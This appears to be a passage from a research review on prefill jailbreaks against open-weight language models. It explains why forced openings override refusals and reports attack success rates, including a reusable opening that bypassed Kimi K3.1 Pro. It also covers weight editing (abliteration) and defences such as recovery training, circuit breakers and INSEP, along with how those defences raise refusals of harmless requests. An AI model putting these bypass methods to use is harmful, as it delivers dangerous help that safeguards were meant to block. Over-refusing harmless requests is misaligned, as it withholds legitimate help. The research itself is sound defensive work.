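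### What happens inside a model during a prefill

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, July 2026) studied this combination under a prefill. The main tests used four small open-weight models from three families, with a short agreeing phrase as the prefill. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. To measure recognition of harm, Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations at the last token of the request and returns a score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

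| Model | Refusals, no prefill | Refusals, with prefill | Harm score of requests it complied with | Harm score of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 | 0.048 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3-mini-3.8B | 100% | 0% | 0.907 | 0.122 |

The prefill also worked on larger models, though less completely. Refusals fell from 98% to 24% on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and from 100% to 15% on a Phi model with 14 billion. Kwon checked 48 replies from the smallest Qwen model that didn't count as refusals and found harmful content in 45.

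A prefill could not have changed the harm scores, because activations at a token depend only on that token and the text before it, and the prefill comes after the request. The models complied with requests they had represented as plainly harmful, so a strong opening seems to outweigh the recognition of harm. Recognition still had some effect when the opening was weaker. The model then refused 41 of 70 harmful requests, and the harm score partly predicted which ones. A refused request scored higher than an answered one between 63% and 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

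The probe gave an average score of only 0.49 to harmful requests phrased differently from its training examples, so it would not work as a general detector.

#### Where the refusal fails

Kwon next added the harm direction back into the activations at different points in the reply to see where it would restore refusals. On 100 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding it across the first half of the reply, including the prefill, restored refusal 42% of the time, compared with 41% when it was added across the whole reply. Adding it only to the second half restored refusal just 6% of the time, even at double strength, and adding it only at the first position did so 9% of the time. Whether the model refuses therefore depends on an early stretch of several tokens.

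Any large disturbance might change how a model responds, so Kwon compared these changes with controls. At one setting, the harm direction restored refusal on 48% of requests, while random directions of the same size did so on 14%, so part of the effect was specific to harm. In another test, replacing all the activations at the start of the reply with those from harmful requests restored every refusal, but so did using activations from harmless requests. Kwon therefore discounted that result as disruption.

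The most effective change used the average difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it complied. Adding this difference to the activations during the first half of the reply restored refusal on 74% of requests that Kwon had not used to compute it, while a random change of the same size restored none. The same intervention raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%. The information needed to refuse is evidently available to the model, but it is spread over many activation directions.

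#### Blocking attention to the opening

These tests located the failure but didn't show what kept the model complying. Kwon suspected attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens when computing the next one. Before the main experiment, Kwon wrote down this hypothesis and the result that would count against it. The experiment blocked attention from the early part of the reply to the prefilled words in every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

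| Attention blocked | Refusals | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% |
| Early reply to prefill | 24% | 18% |
| Late reply to prefill | 4% | 53% |
| Whole reply to prefill | 29% | 3% |
| Early reply to other prompt tokens, same amount | 1% | 50% |

The last row is the control. Because some tokens attract far more attention than others, Kwon chose a set of prompt tokens that normally received about as much attention as the prefill. The figures in that row average three such sets, but the main comparison used only one. In that comparison, blocking attention to the prefill restored 21 percentage points more refusals than blocking attention to the control set, with a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 30. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0% to 4%. Results for Phi-3-mini were almost the same, with 25% refusals against 1% for the control.

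This kind of blocking can't affect the first token the model writes, because the model computes it at the last token of the prefill. The experiment therefore tests what keeps the model complying after it has started. Even with the blocking, the model refused only about a quarter of the harmful requests, so early attention to the opening can be only part of the mechanism.

#### The same dependence without safety training

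Kwon repeated the experiment on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has no safety training. Blocking early attention to the opening cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. On the 7-billion-parameter base model, it fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% for the control. The opening influences the rest of the reply in much the same way whether or not a developer has taught the model to refuse. Safety training mainly affects what the model writes when that influence weakens. The chat model tends to refuse, while the base model's text gets worse.

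The evidence from larger models is mixed. On the 7-billion-parameter chat model, blocking attention did not bring refusals back, although harmful content dropped to zero, compared with 23% under the control. Most of the detailed experiments used only Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini, which are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and outsiders cannot run such tests on closed-weight models.

### Consistency, missing practice or a suppressed signal

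Researchers have proposed three explanations for why a prefill works. The model may continue in the direction its reply has already taken, it may have had too little training on replies that start badly, or the opening may suppress an internal signal to refuse. The evidence favours the first as the main cause, and the second as the reason ordinary safety training doesn't overcome it. The refusal signal does weaken, but that may be a result of the same process.

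If consistency is the cause, an opening should be able to steer a model towards refusal as well as compliance, it should work on models without safety training, and text inserted in the middle of a reply should have a similar effect. Qi's refusal openings and Kwon's base models support the first two predictions. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested the third in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* and found that a short harmful passage could turn a reply even after a genuine refusal had begun, with success rates above 75% on chat models from the Llama 2 and Gemma 2 families. Shallow alignment alone cannot explain this, because the protected opening words were already in place.

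Lyu and colleagues also measured the tendency directly. For 256 harmful requests, each with a sample refusal and a sample harmful answer, they recorded how much probability two Llama base models gave to each successive token of each reply. For both kinds of reply, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off at around one half, which is high for open-ended text. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) attributes a related jailbreak to competition between attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) that favour continuing the text and those that favour safety.

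If models fail to turn back because they lack practice, training on bad starts should help, and help most in the situations practised. Both predictions hold. Qi's team cut the success rate of a five-token prefill to 2.8% by training on such examples. In Lyu's experiments on Llama 2, a 25-token prefill succeeded 75.3% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 3.8% of the time after practice with harmful openings. After the same practice, a harmful passage placed later in the reply still succeeded 18.4% of the time.

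Consistency may also explain why ordinary training provides so little of this practice. Training adjusts the weights θ using gradients, which measure how much a small change in the weights would alter a prediction. Lyu and colleagues proved that if a base model already gives the next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, then

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t}) \rVert < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

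where *C* limits how strongly the weights can affect the model's raw scores for each token. The smaller the model's doubt ε, the less there is for training to change. Once a sample refusal has got past "I cannot", even a base model can predict much of the rest, so training works mostly on the opening words. The proof assumes near-certainty, whereas the measured probabilities were about one half, so it describes an idealised version of the effect. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also argues that gradients concentrate on early tokens, partly because those tokens influence every later prediction.

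If jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal signal, that signal should fall during an attack, and restoring it should bring refusals back. Jailbreaks that change the prompt often fit this pattern. Arditi and colleagues found that nonsense text from an automated search suppressed the refusal direction, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports a marked decline under jailbreak prompts more generally. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that requests disguised as code suppressed both the refusal signal and the harm signal, but DAN prompts suppressed only the refusal signal. Under DAN, both signals came back strongly during the reply, but too late to change its course.

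Prefills also weaken the refusal signal. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) found that by the end of a prefill this signal had faded to the level seen with harmless requests, although the harm signal was still detectable. Restoring the refusal signal sharply reduced attack success. Recognition of harm may even improve as a harmful reply gets longer, but *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found this mainly when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the activations there.

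Activations depend partly on the words at the point of measurement, so a weaker signal doesn't show that the opening has switched off a safety mechanism. In one of Kwon's tests, the prefill lowered a reading along the harm direction at the start of the reply from 2.80 to 0.22, but an unrelated, harmless opening lowered it more, to −0.82. Kwon's base-model results also show that an opening can keep a model producing harmful text when there is no safety mechanism to suppress.

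Kwon found a small effect specific to safety training. When blocking attention made compliance less likely, about 24% of the lost probability went to refusal words in the chat model, compared with 3% in the base model. A suppressed refusal mechanism could have been recovering, or the chat model could have learned to refuse when nothing else is likely. Kwon could not tell which from this experiment.

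## The return of the method with capable open-weight models, 2025 and 2026

Kwon's experiments showed how an opening keeps small models complying. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI reported the largest study of prefills up to then. They tested whether prefills also worked on the open-weight models of the day, some with hundreds of billions of parameters, and covered 50 models from six developers. FAR.AI later tested two newer Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

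### Why researchers returned to prefills

A simple explanation for the renewed interest is that open-weight models had become nearly as capable as the best closed ones, and anyone running them could write the start of a reply and remove any outside filters. Users already had that control in 2023, when Vega and colleagues primed Llama 2. Only the models' abilities had changed, so if this explanation is right, interest should have grown as open models caught up.

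Struppek and colleagues give much the same reasons. They write that closed models used to be clearly better, that open models have narrowed the gap, and that weaknesses in open models therefore matter more. Another reason they give is that earlier studies had tried only a few openings on a few models. The studies they list run from 2023 to January 2026, so research on prefills never stopped, and their own study mainly continued it on a much larger scale.

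The gap between open models and the best closed ones varied with the date and the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates this gap as the number of months before an open model matches the best closed ones. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put it at four to eight months, after two years of narrowing. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, while the Chinese models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven.

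A lag of a few months can still leave a model far behind when the best models are improving quickly. In July, UK AISI and the US government AI-testing centre CAISI (2026) had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempt a simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. It developed no exploits of the most serious kind in 41 attempts, while those models averaged 20.

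For someone seeking forbidden help, though, the gap is smaller than these scores suggest, because the evaluators tested the US models without the external safeguards that the public versions have. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

In October, Moonshot released an upgraded version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

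The dates broadly fit the explanation, but the February study came before open models were closest to matching closed ones. Struppek and colleagues wrote then that open models still fell short of the latest closed models and that the gap might narrow. They were partly anticipating a danger that was nearer by the time FAR.AI ran its tests.

### How the February study counted success

The main test used 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Struppek and colleagues defined 23 kinds of opening, most of them new. They prepared five versions of each kind for every request, so each model received each request 115 times.

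Two automated judges scored the answers. One, from OpenAI, rated from 0 to 5 how much an answer would help someone do harm. The researchers required at least a 4, which meant detailed guidance that was very likely to work. The other, from the developer of the Qwen models, gave only a yes or no. The researchers did not show either judge the opening they had supplied, so its agreeable wording could not count as help. In the main results, an answer counted as a success only if both judges passed it.

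The study reports two attack success rates. Let $R$ be the set of requests, and let $S(r,a)$ be 1 if at least one of the five versions of opening *a* obtained real help with request *r*, and 0 otherwise. The rate for the best single kind is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_{a}\; \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} S(r,a)$$

and the rate for any kind is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\; \max_{a} S(r,a)$$

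The best-kind rate is the highest success rate that any single kind of opening achieved over all the requests. The any-kind rate is the share of requests on which at least one of the 23 kinds worked. If there are two requests, and one kind of opening works only on the first and another only on the second, the best-kind rate is 50% and the any-kind rate is 100%.

Both rates allow several tries, which can make a fairly sturdy model look weak. If each try has a 20% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

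$$1-(1-0.2)^5 = 1-0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

Even with a 1% chance of success per try, 115 tries would give a 69% chance of at least one success. To separate the effect of prefills from that of repeated tries, the researchers also sent each plain request 115 times. They divided the answers into 23 groups of five, scored them in the same way and reported the most successful group as the baseline for the best-kind rate. This choice slightly raises the baseline, so prefills need a higher success rate to exceed it.

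The calculation above assumes that every request has the same chance of getting through. Real models turned out to be closer to one that always answers the same fifth of requests and never answers the others. Such a model's average success rate is 20% after one try and still 20% after five.

### Results by model

The table shows results for seven large, recent models. For models with a reasoning stage, the researchers placed the opening at the start of that stage.

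| Model | Plain requests, 5 tries | Plain requests, 115 tries | Best single kind of opening | Any kind of opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | 53.6% | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% | 81.0% | 88.3% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
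| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.6% | 0.6% | 17.3% | 25.1% |

The paper's text puts the best-kind rate for Qwen3-Next Instruct above 90%, but its detailed results give the 87.2% shown here.

Kimi-K2-Thinking shows why the baseline matters. In the most successful group of five tries, it gave real help with 14 of the 179 plain requests, or 7.8%. If every request had had the same chance of success, that rate would have risen to about 85% over 115 tries. It rose to only 8.9%, or 16 requests. Repeating the plain requests therefore added little, but all 179 succeeded with at least one kind of opening.

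By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick gave real help with more than 80% of the plain requests if asked often enough, so a prefill mostly saved time. A prefill also added little for the 13 base models in the study because there was no refusal to get past. Without a prefill, they gave harmful help with between 70% and 98% of requests over 115 tries.

Struppek and colleagues repeated the tests on 313 requests from a broader set that included disinformation, hate and ordinary crime, and the results were similar. The any-kind rate was 96.5% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, 79.6% for Qwen3-Next Thinking and 18.5% for gpt-oss-120b, so the pattern did not depend on one list of weapons questions.

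### Larger models were no safer

Larger models sometimes refused plain requests more reliably than smaller ones, but they were no better at resisting prefills. The Llama 3.1 chat models allow a clean comparison of model sizes because they belong to one generation.

| Llama 3.1 chat model | Plain requests, 115 tries | Best single kind of opening | Any kind of opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 93.3% | 93.3% | 98.3% |
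| 70 billion | 81.0% | 93.3% | 98.3% |
| 405 billion | 67.0% | 91.1% | 97.2% |

Any-kind rates this close to 100% leave little room for differences, but the best-kind rates were almost flat too. In one Qwen family with a reasoning stage, the any-kind rate rose with model size, from 70% to 78% to 84%. Struppek and colleagues concluded that vulnerability depends more on training than on the number of parameters. This fits the explanation that models get too little practice at turning back, which adding parameters doesn't change.

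### The kind of opening mattered

Across six of the recent models, a generic statement of agreement obtained real help with 19.6% of requests on average, while the strongest kind of opening did so with 73.7%. The same models gave real help with about 16% of plain requests in five tries, so generic agreement was hardly better than repeating the plain request.

These results differ sharply from earlier ones. A short agreeing phrase had almost eliminated refusals in Kwon's small models, and Vega and colleagues had obtained harmful answers from Llama 2 with simple openings. Developers may have trained newer models to recover from the most obvious opening without making them recover in general. Scoring explains part of the difference, because Kwon counted answers that agreed and then stayed vague as compliance, while the February study did not.

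A developer who tests only a generic opening could badly underestimate the weakness. The strongest kind of opening worked better on some models than on others, and some kinds worked on only one or two. Openings with scrambled or broken text generally did poorly. We would expect this if a prefill works because the model tends to continue text consistently, since garbled text gives little indication of what a fluent answer should say next.

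The 73.7% figure still counts a request as successful if any of five tries works. The average success rate per try lies between about 23%, if all requests and models were equally vulnerable, and 73.7%, if each request either always or never succeeded. The study's main measures don't show where in that range it falls.

### What a reasoning stage changed

Struppek and colleagues found that an opening placed in the reasoning stage sometimes corrupted the model's judgement of the request, but that the model sometimes detected the problem and recovered.

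The gpt-oss models recovered most often. With an opening in the reasoning stage, gpt-oss-120b gave real help with only 25% of requests across all 23 kinds. It usually explained briefly why its rules did not allow the request, then refused in the final answer. OpenAI had trained these models to reason about written safety rules, which probably helps explain the result. The study did not test the effect of that training separately.

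Qwen3-Next Thinking also resisted the method better than its peers. The most effective kind of opening succeeded on 32% of requests to it, compared with 87% for Qwen3-Next Instruct, which has the same number of parameters but no reasoning stage. A reasoning stage does not guarantee this protection, because Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 also reason before answering, and the most effective kind of opening succeeded on more than 90% of requests to them. How a developer trains the reasoning seems to matter more than whether the model reasons.

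Kimi-K2-Thinking, GLM-4.7 and models in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families gave harmful help while reasoning and then refused in the final answer. The harmful text was usually well organised, and the researchers counted it as a successful attack despite the refusal. This is the right way to count for an open-weight model, because whoever runs it can read all of its output. A company hosting the same model could hide or screen the reasoning, so the final refusal would offer more protection.

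The protection also depended on the model doing its own reasoning. When the researchers skipped or imitated that stage, gpt-oss gave real help with more than 90% of requests, and Qwen3-Next Thinking also became much more vulnerable. This is consistent with shallow alignment, although the protected part is now the opening of the reasoning instead of the first words of the answer.

Skipping the reasoning also made gpt-oss less capable. With most kinds of opening, its score on a mathematics test fell from 96.2% by between 10 and 54 percentage points. This hinders an attacker who needs help with a hard technical problem, but gives little protection against requests for facts, which need little reasoning. Models that kept their reasoning lost little or no ability under most openings.

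### How much the success rates can tell us

The figures depend heavily on the judges. For plain requests to gpt-oss-120b, the Qwen judge flagged at least one of the 115 answers on 47% of requests, while OpenAI's judge found real help on 8%. Both judges counted the same answer as a success on only one request. Requiring them to agree removed many doubtful successes but may also have removed genuine ones.

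Requiring both judges to pass the same answer has an especially large effect on the result for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The best kind of opening succeeded on 32% of requests under that rule, compared with 88% according to OpenAI's judge alone and 97% according to Qwen's. The model's relative resistance is therefore less certain than the 32% suggests. For gpt-oss-120b, at least one kind of opening succeeded on 40% of requests under one judge and 84% under the other, but on 25% under both. Each judge also came from the developer of some of the models it scored, and may classify those models' answers more or less accurately than others.

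Struppek and colleagues read some of the answers and found a small number of errors in both directions, which did not seem to alter the overall trends. They did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, because that would have required specialists in dangerous subjects. They expect most to be largely correct because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. That expectation is reasonable for widely known facts but less so for unusual procedures, where a confident answer could contain an error that makes it useless.

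Most of the requests asked for general information and needed little reasoning. The study did not test highly specialised problems, such as adapting a complicated procedure to particular materials. The researchers expect prefills to work there too, but acknowledge that the success rate and answer quality might differ. The results are strong evidence that prefills overcome refusals, but much weaker evidence of how much they would help someone carry out an attack.

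People can also get around refusals in an open-weight model by editing its weights. For comparison, the researchers tested copies of three models that other people had already edited to remove refusals. These copies gave real help with between 78% and 98% of requests over five tries, roughly matching the prefill results. A separate AI judge usually preferred the edited copies' answers for the two Qwen models and the prefilled answers for gpt-oss. Better resistance to prefills would close the easiest route around refusals, but anyone could still remove them by changing the weights.

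### DeepSeek-V4-Pro: three routes to the same result

In May 2026, FAR.AI compared a prefill with ordinary prompts. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked every direct request, but each of the three jailbreaks they then tried succeeded almost every time.

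| Method | Attack success rate | Approximate effort |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0% | None |
| Published jailbreak prompt | 100% | 15 minutes |
| New prompt-based jailbreak | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| Prefill | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

The prefill took the most work and needed the most access, but did no better than the prompts. The published jailbreak, written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media, worked on the new model unchanged. The prefill's success was therefore only one symptom of weak refusal training, and blocking prefill would have left two easier methods available.

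The researchers ran all three through DeepSeek's official API, so they did not need to download the model or remove any filters. This complicates the explanation that interest returned mainly because of what people can do with a model on their own computers. DeepSeek could have screened requests and answers on its own service, but nearly all the attempts still succeeded. Running the model privately matters more when a service has effective filters, or when the developer fixes a weakness in the service that remains in downloaded copies.

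*Security Stress Test* reports that the jailbroken model also kept nearly all its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding. A jailbreak would be less worrying if it badly impaired the model, as happened to gpt-oss's mathematics scores when its reasoning was skipped.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's refusals were less firm when AISI tested its hacking ability. The model occasionally refused tasks, mainly those that involved working out how a program operated, but the evaluators got past these refusals by repeating the task a few times. The perfect score FAR.AI gave the model for direct requests therefore isn't a general measure of how it responds to harmful or potentially harmful work, especially in hacking, where the same task can serve attackers and defenders.

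### Kimi K3.1 Pro: one opening for every request

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 4 November, according to Constantin. On 9 November, FAR.AI published its test of the model in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026). In the test, the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, but it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% with a short prefill.

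The researchers used the same text for every request, and it worked in every area they tested. In the February study, each request had its own set of openings and five attempts with each kind. A single reusable text is more worrying because once one person finds it, others can copy it without understanding why it works. The 99.4% figure is the highest rate they found, not an average.

As well as relying on refusals, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before the open release, Constantin reports. This safeguard can still work against a prefill, which can make a model willing to answer but can't give it knowledge or skills it never acquired. The removal had a modest effect, however. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, and the released version solved 81%. The released version was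 still much better at hacking than the older Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%, and its refusals were still easy to bypass.

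## Training a model to turn back after a harmful start

Ordinary safety training gives a model almost no practice at refusing once a harmful reply has begun. Since 2024, researchers have tried to provide that practice, or to change the model's activations so that a harmful reply breaks down by itself.

### Examples that begin badly and then refuse

Qi and colleagues proposed the simplest version in the paper where they described shallow alignment. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. To make a training example, they kept only the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer, even if it ended mid-sentence, and attached the refusal. The result reads oddly, and ordinary training data contain almost nothing like it.

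The model trains on these "safety recovery examples" alongside harmless requests. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

In the first term, *x* is a harmful request, $h_{\le k}$ is the start of the harmful answer and *r* is the refusal. The term shrinks as the model becomes more likely to refuse after that start. The harmful tokens serve only as context, so the training doesn't reward the model for writing them. In the second term, *x′* is a harmless request and *y′* is the answer the model gave before this training. This term discourages the model from changing answers that were already fine. Qi's team set α to 0.2, giving harmless requests four fifths of the weight.

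In half of the recovery examples *k* was zero, which makes them ordinary refusals. In the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), which applied a similar idea to the reasoning stage, gives a reason to mix the two. It found that a model trained only on bad starts came to rely on them and did not learn to begin safe reasoning by itself. That model scored lower on safety than models trained on a mixture.

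Qi's team could not rerun Meta's original safety training, so they gave the finished Llama 2 chat model extra training in turning back after a harmful start, then attacked it again.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for added text | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling under varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

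The training made the model only slightly less useful. An automated judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time before the training and 49.5% after it. This is a broad measure of quality, though, and could miss a rise in refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous.

The model improved most against prefills, which it had practised in training. The training included openings of up to 100 tokens and the tests stopped at 40, so the table shows how well the model learned what it practised, but not whether it can recover from longer openings. *Any-Depth Alignment* examines those.

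### Circuit breakers

Recovery examples teach a model what to write after a bad start. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) targeted the model's activations instead in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They reasoned that many different attacks lead to the same kind of harmful text, so a model that cannot maintain the internal state needed to write it should resist even attacks not used in its training.

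Their method compares two copies of a model, one frozen and one in training, as both read the same text. Let $a_{\text{old}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ be the two copies' activations. The training uses two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(a_{\text{old}}, a_{\text{new}})\big) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert a_{\text{old}} - a_{\text{new}} \rVert_2$$

The rerouting loss applies to harmful text. It uses the cosine between the new activations and the old ones, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and training pushes it down to 0. The retention loss keeps the activations where they were on harmless text and refusals. Training starts with all the weight on rerouting and gradually shifts it towards retention until the two count equally.

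A model that already refuses well rarely enters the harmful state, so it is hard to train on that state. Zou's team solved this by removing the harmful requests from the training data and keeping only the answers. The model therefore learned to react to a harmful reply itself, regardless of what had led to it. When the circuit breaker works, the reply turns into a refusal or nonsense.

In the first tests, the training cut the success rate of prefills from 84.9% to 3.3% on a Llama 3 chat model with 8 billion parameters and from 95.0% to 4.9% on a Mistral model, although it had not targeted prefills. Scores on general tests of ability fell by less than 1%. The researchers also saw the Llama model's activations change sharply while it was still reading the prefilled words.

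Later tests were less favourable. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) reached a 100% success rate with an attack that requires full access to the model's numerical inputs. This attack is much more demanding than a prefill, but the original paper had reported that its models largely resisted it.

In a broader test, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues at J.P. Morgan (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained circuit breakers on eight open-weight models with the published settings. They scored replies with StrongREJECT, a classifier that rates compliance with a forbidden request from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-14B, the score under a prefill was 0.475 both with and without circuit breakers. On a newer Mistral model, the score fell from 0.773 to 0.010, but only 62% of that model's replies remained coherent.

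Poor settings explain some of the weak results. The default settings had also made almost no difference on Qwen2.5-7B, but when the researchers tried 100 configurations, one of the best cut the prefill score from 0.101 to 0.013 and kept 96% of replies coherent. Developers therefore can't assume that settings chosen for one model will work on another.

### Changing the order of likely tokens

*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, criticises recovery examples, arguing that a model can rank refusal first while harmful continuations stay among its likely next tokens.

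Training a model to refuse after a harmful opening can leave a harmful word as its second most likely choice, because the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to each word of the sample refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the first word of the refusal a probability of 98% and a harmful word 1.5%. The loss at that point is −log 0.98, or about 0.02. It would be the same if the harmful word's 1.5% were spread over a hundred harmless words instead.

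The paper proposes training the model to match the ranks of tokens as well as their probabilities. Recovery examples represent a distribution of desired replies in which refusals are common and harmful continuations are not. A model that ranked tokens in the same order as that distribution would rank harmful words far down, even if their probabilities were already small.

PRESTO (short for "prefill attention stopping") penalizes the model during training for attending to the harmful words of the prefill. If later tokens draw less on the prefill, it should do less to raise the probability of any harmful continuation, including those that aren't the most likely.

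Kwon's experiments make this plausible, since manually blocking such attention removed nearly all the harmful content. But it restored refusals less than a third of the time, so a model trained with PRESTO has to learn to give a good reply as well as to ignore a harmful start.

PRESTO reduced the average StrongREJECT score by a factor of up to 4.7 across three widely used open-weight models under the attack that exploits lower-ranked tokens. But a ratio doesn't show how much harm remains. A fall from 0.94 to 0.20 and one from 0.47 to 0.10 would both be 4.7-fold reductions, but the first model would still score twice as high for harmfulness as the second.

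### Protecting the refusal direction as well

Anyone who can prefill an open-weight model can also edit its weights. The usual edit, called abliteration, estimates the refusal direction as Arditi and colleagues did and removes it from the weights. INSEP trains a model to resist both abliteration and prefills.

It starts from the signal that the edit needs. Let *p* be the position of a request's activations along the estimated refusal direction. Brugere and colleagues measure how well *p* separates the two kinds of request:

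$$d = \frac{(\bar p_{\text{harmful}} - \bar p_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\mathrm{Var}(p_{\text{harmful}}) + \mathrm{Var}(p_{\text{harmless}})}$$

*d* is large when the two averages are far apart compared with the spread within each group, and close to zero when the groups overlap. When they overlap, the difference between the averages is little help in locating refusal. At each training step, the method takes 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, picks the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart, and trains the model to make the two groups overlap.

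Reducing *d* alone could destroy refusal altogether, so the full objective has three more terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = 4\,\frac{d}{d_0} + 4R + 2C + 2P$$

Here $d_0$ is the separation before training. *R* preserves the model's existing refusals of harmful requests, and *C* preserves its existing answers to harmless ones. *P*, a different form of Qi's idea, trains the model to refuse after an agreeing opening. The method picks an opening from a pool of 86 each time so that the model doesn't learn to refuse only after one particular phrase. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights for 150 steps.

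The model can still recognise harm after this training. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the refusal direction ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 99.7% of the time before training and 48.8% afterwards, which is about chance. A different direction still ranked them correctly 99.9% of the time, but removing it did not stop the model from refusing. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately.

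The evaluation tested five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four attacks edited the weights: the standard removal of the refusal direction, a variant that also adds an offset, one that removes several directions at once, and an automated search for the most effective edit. The fifth was a prefill, with openings that had not appeared in training. The average harm score across all five attacks fell from 0.499 to 0.083. For the prefill alone, it fell from 0.339 to 0.036, and most of the remainder came from one Mistral model, which still scored 0.231.

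Training without each term in turn showed that the terms protect against different attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out the varied openings raised the prefill score from 0.022 to 0.062. Leaving out the separation term did not hurt resistance to prefills, but it raised the score after the standard weight edit from 0.052 to 0.381. Training on harmful starts therefore does little to protect against weight edits, so a developer who wants protection from both attacks has to train for each.

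### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would pass every test described so far. In a similar case from INSEP's experiments, the Qwen model without the term that preserves ordinary answers scored lower for harm than the full version under all five attacks. But it also refused 29% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the full version, and about 40% of its replies were incoherent.

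The full version of INSEP has smaller but not negligible side effects. Averaged over the eight models, the refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 6.1% to 10.5%. Phi-4 did worst, rising from 10.3% to 21.7%. The test requests were designed to look suspicious, so the rates in everyday use would probably be lower. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by three to four points for four models and held steady or rose for the others.

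How often circuit breakers make a model refuse harmless requests depends heavily on what the model trains on and which requests it then receives. When Zou's team tested the Llama 3 model on messages from real users, refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used circuit breakers to train models to resist jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation. The success rate of one such attack on the same Llama model fell from 58.5% to 16.5%, but refusals on a test of harmless questions that look suspicious rose from 8% to 36%. Three other training methods also increased such refusals in all three models the team tested.

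Lu and colleagues traced the problem to harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as what a drug does to the body. Both kinds of question produce similar activations in the model, so training that disrupts one set also disrupts the other. The researchers added a loss that pushes the two sets apart before erasing the harmful one. The attack's success rate stayed at 16.5%, while refusals on the same test returned to 8%. On another test, refusals still rose from 14% to 29%.

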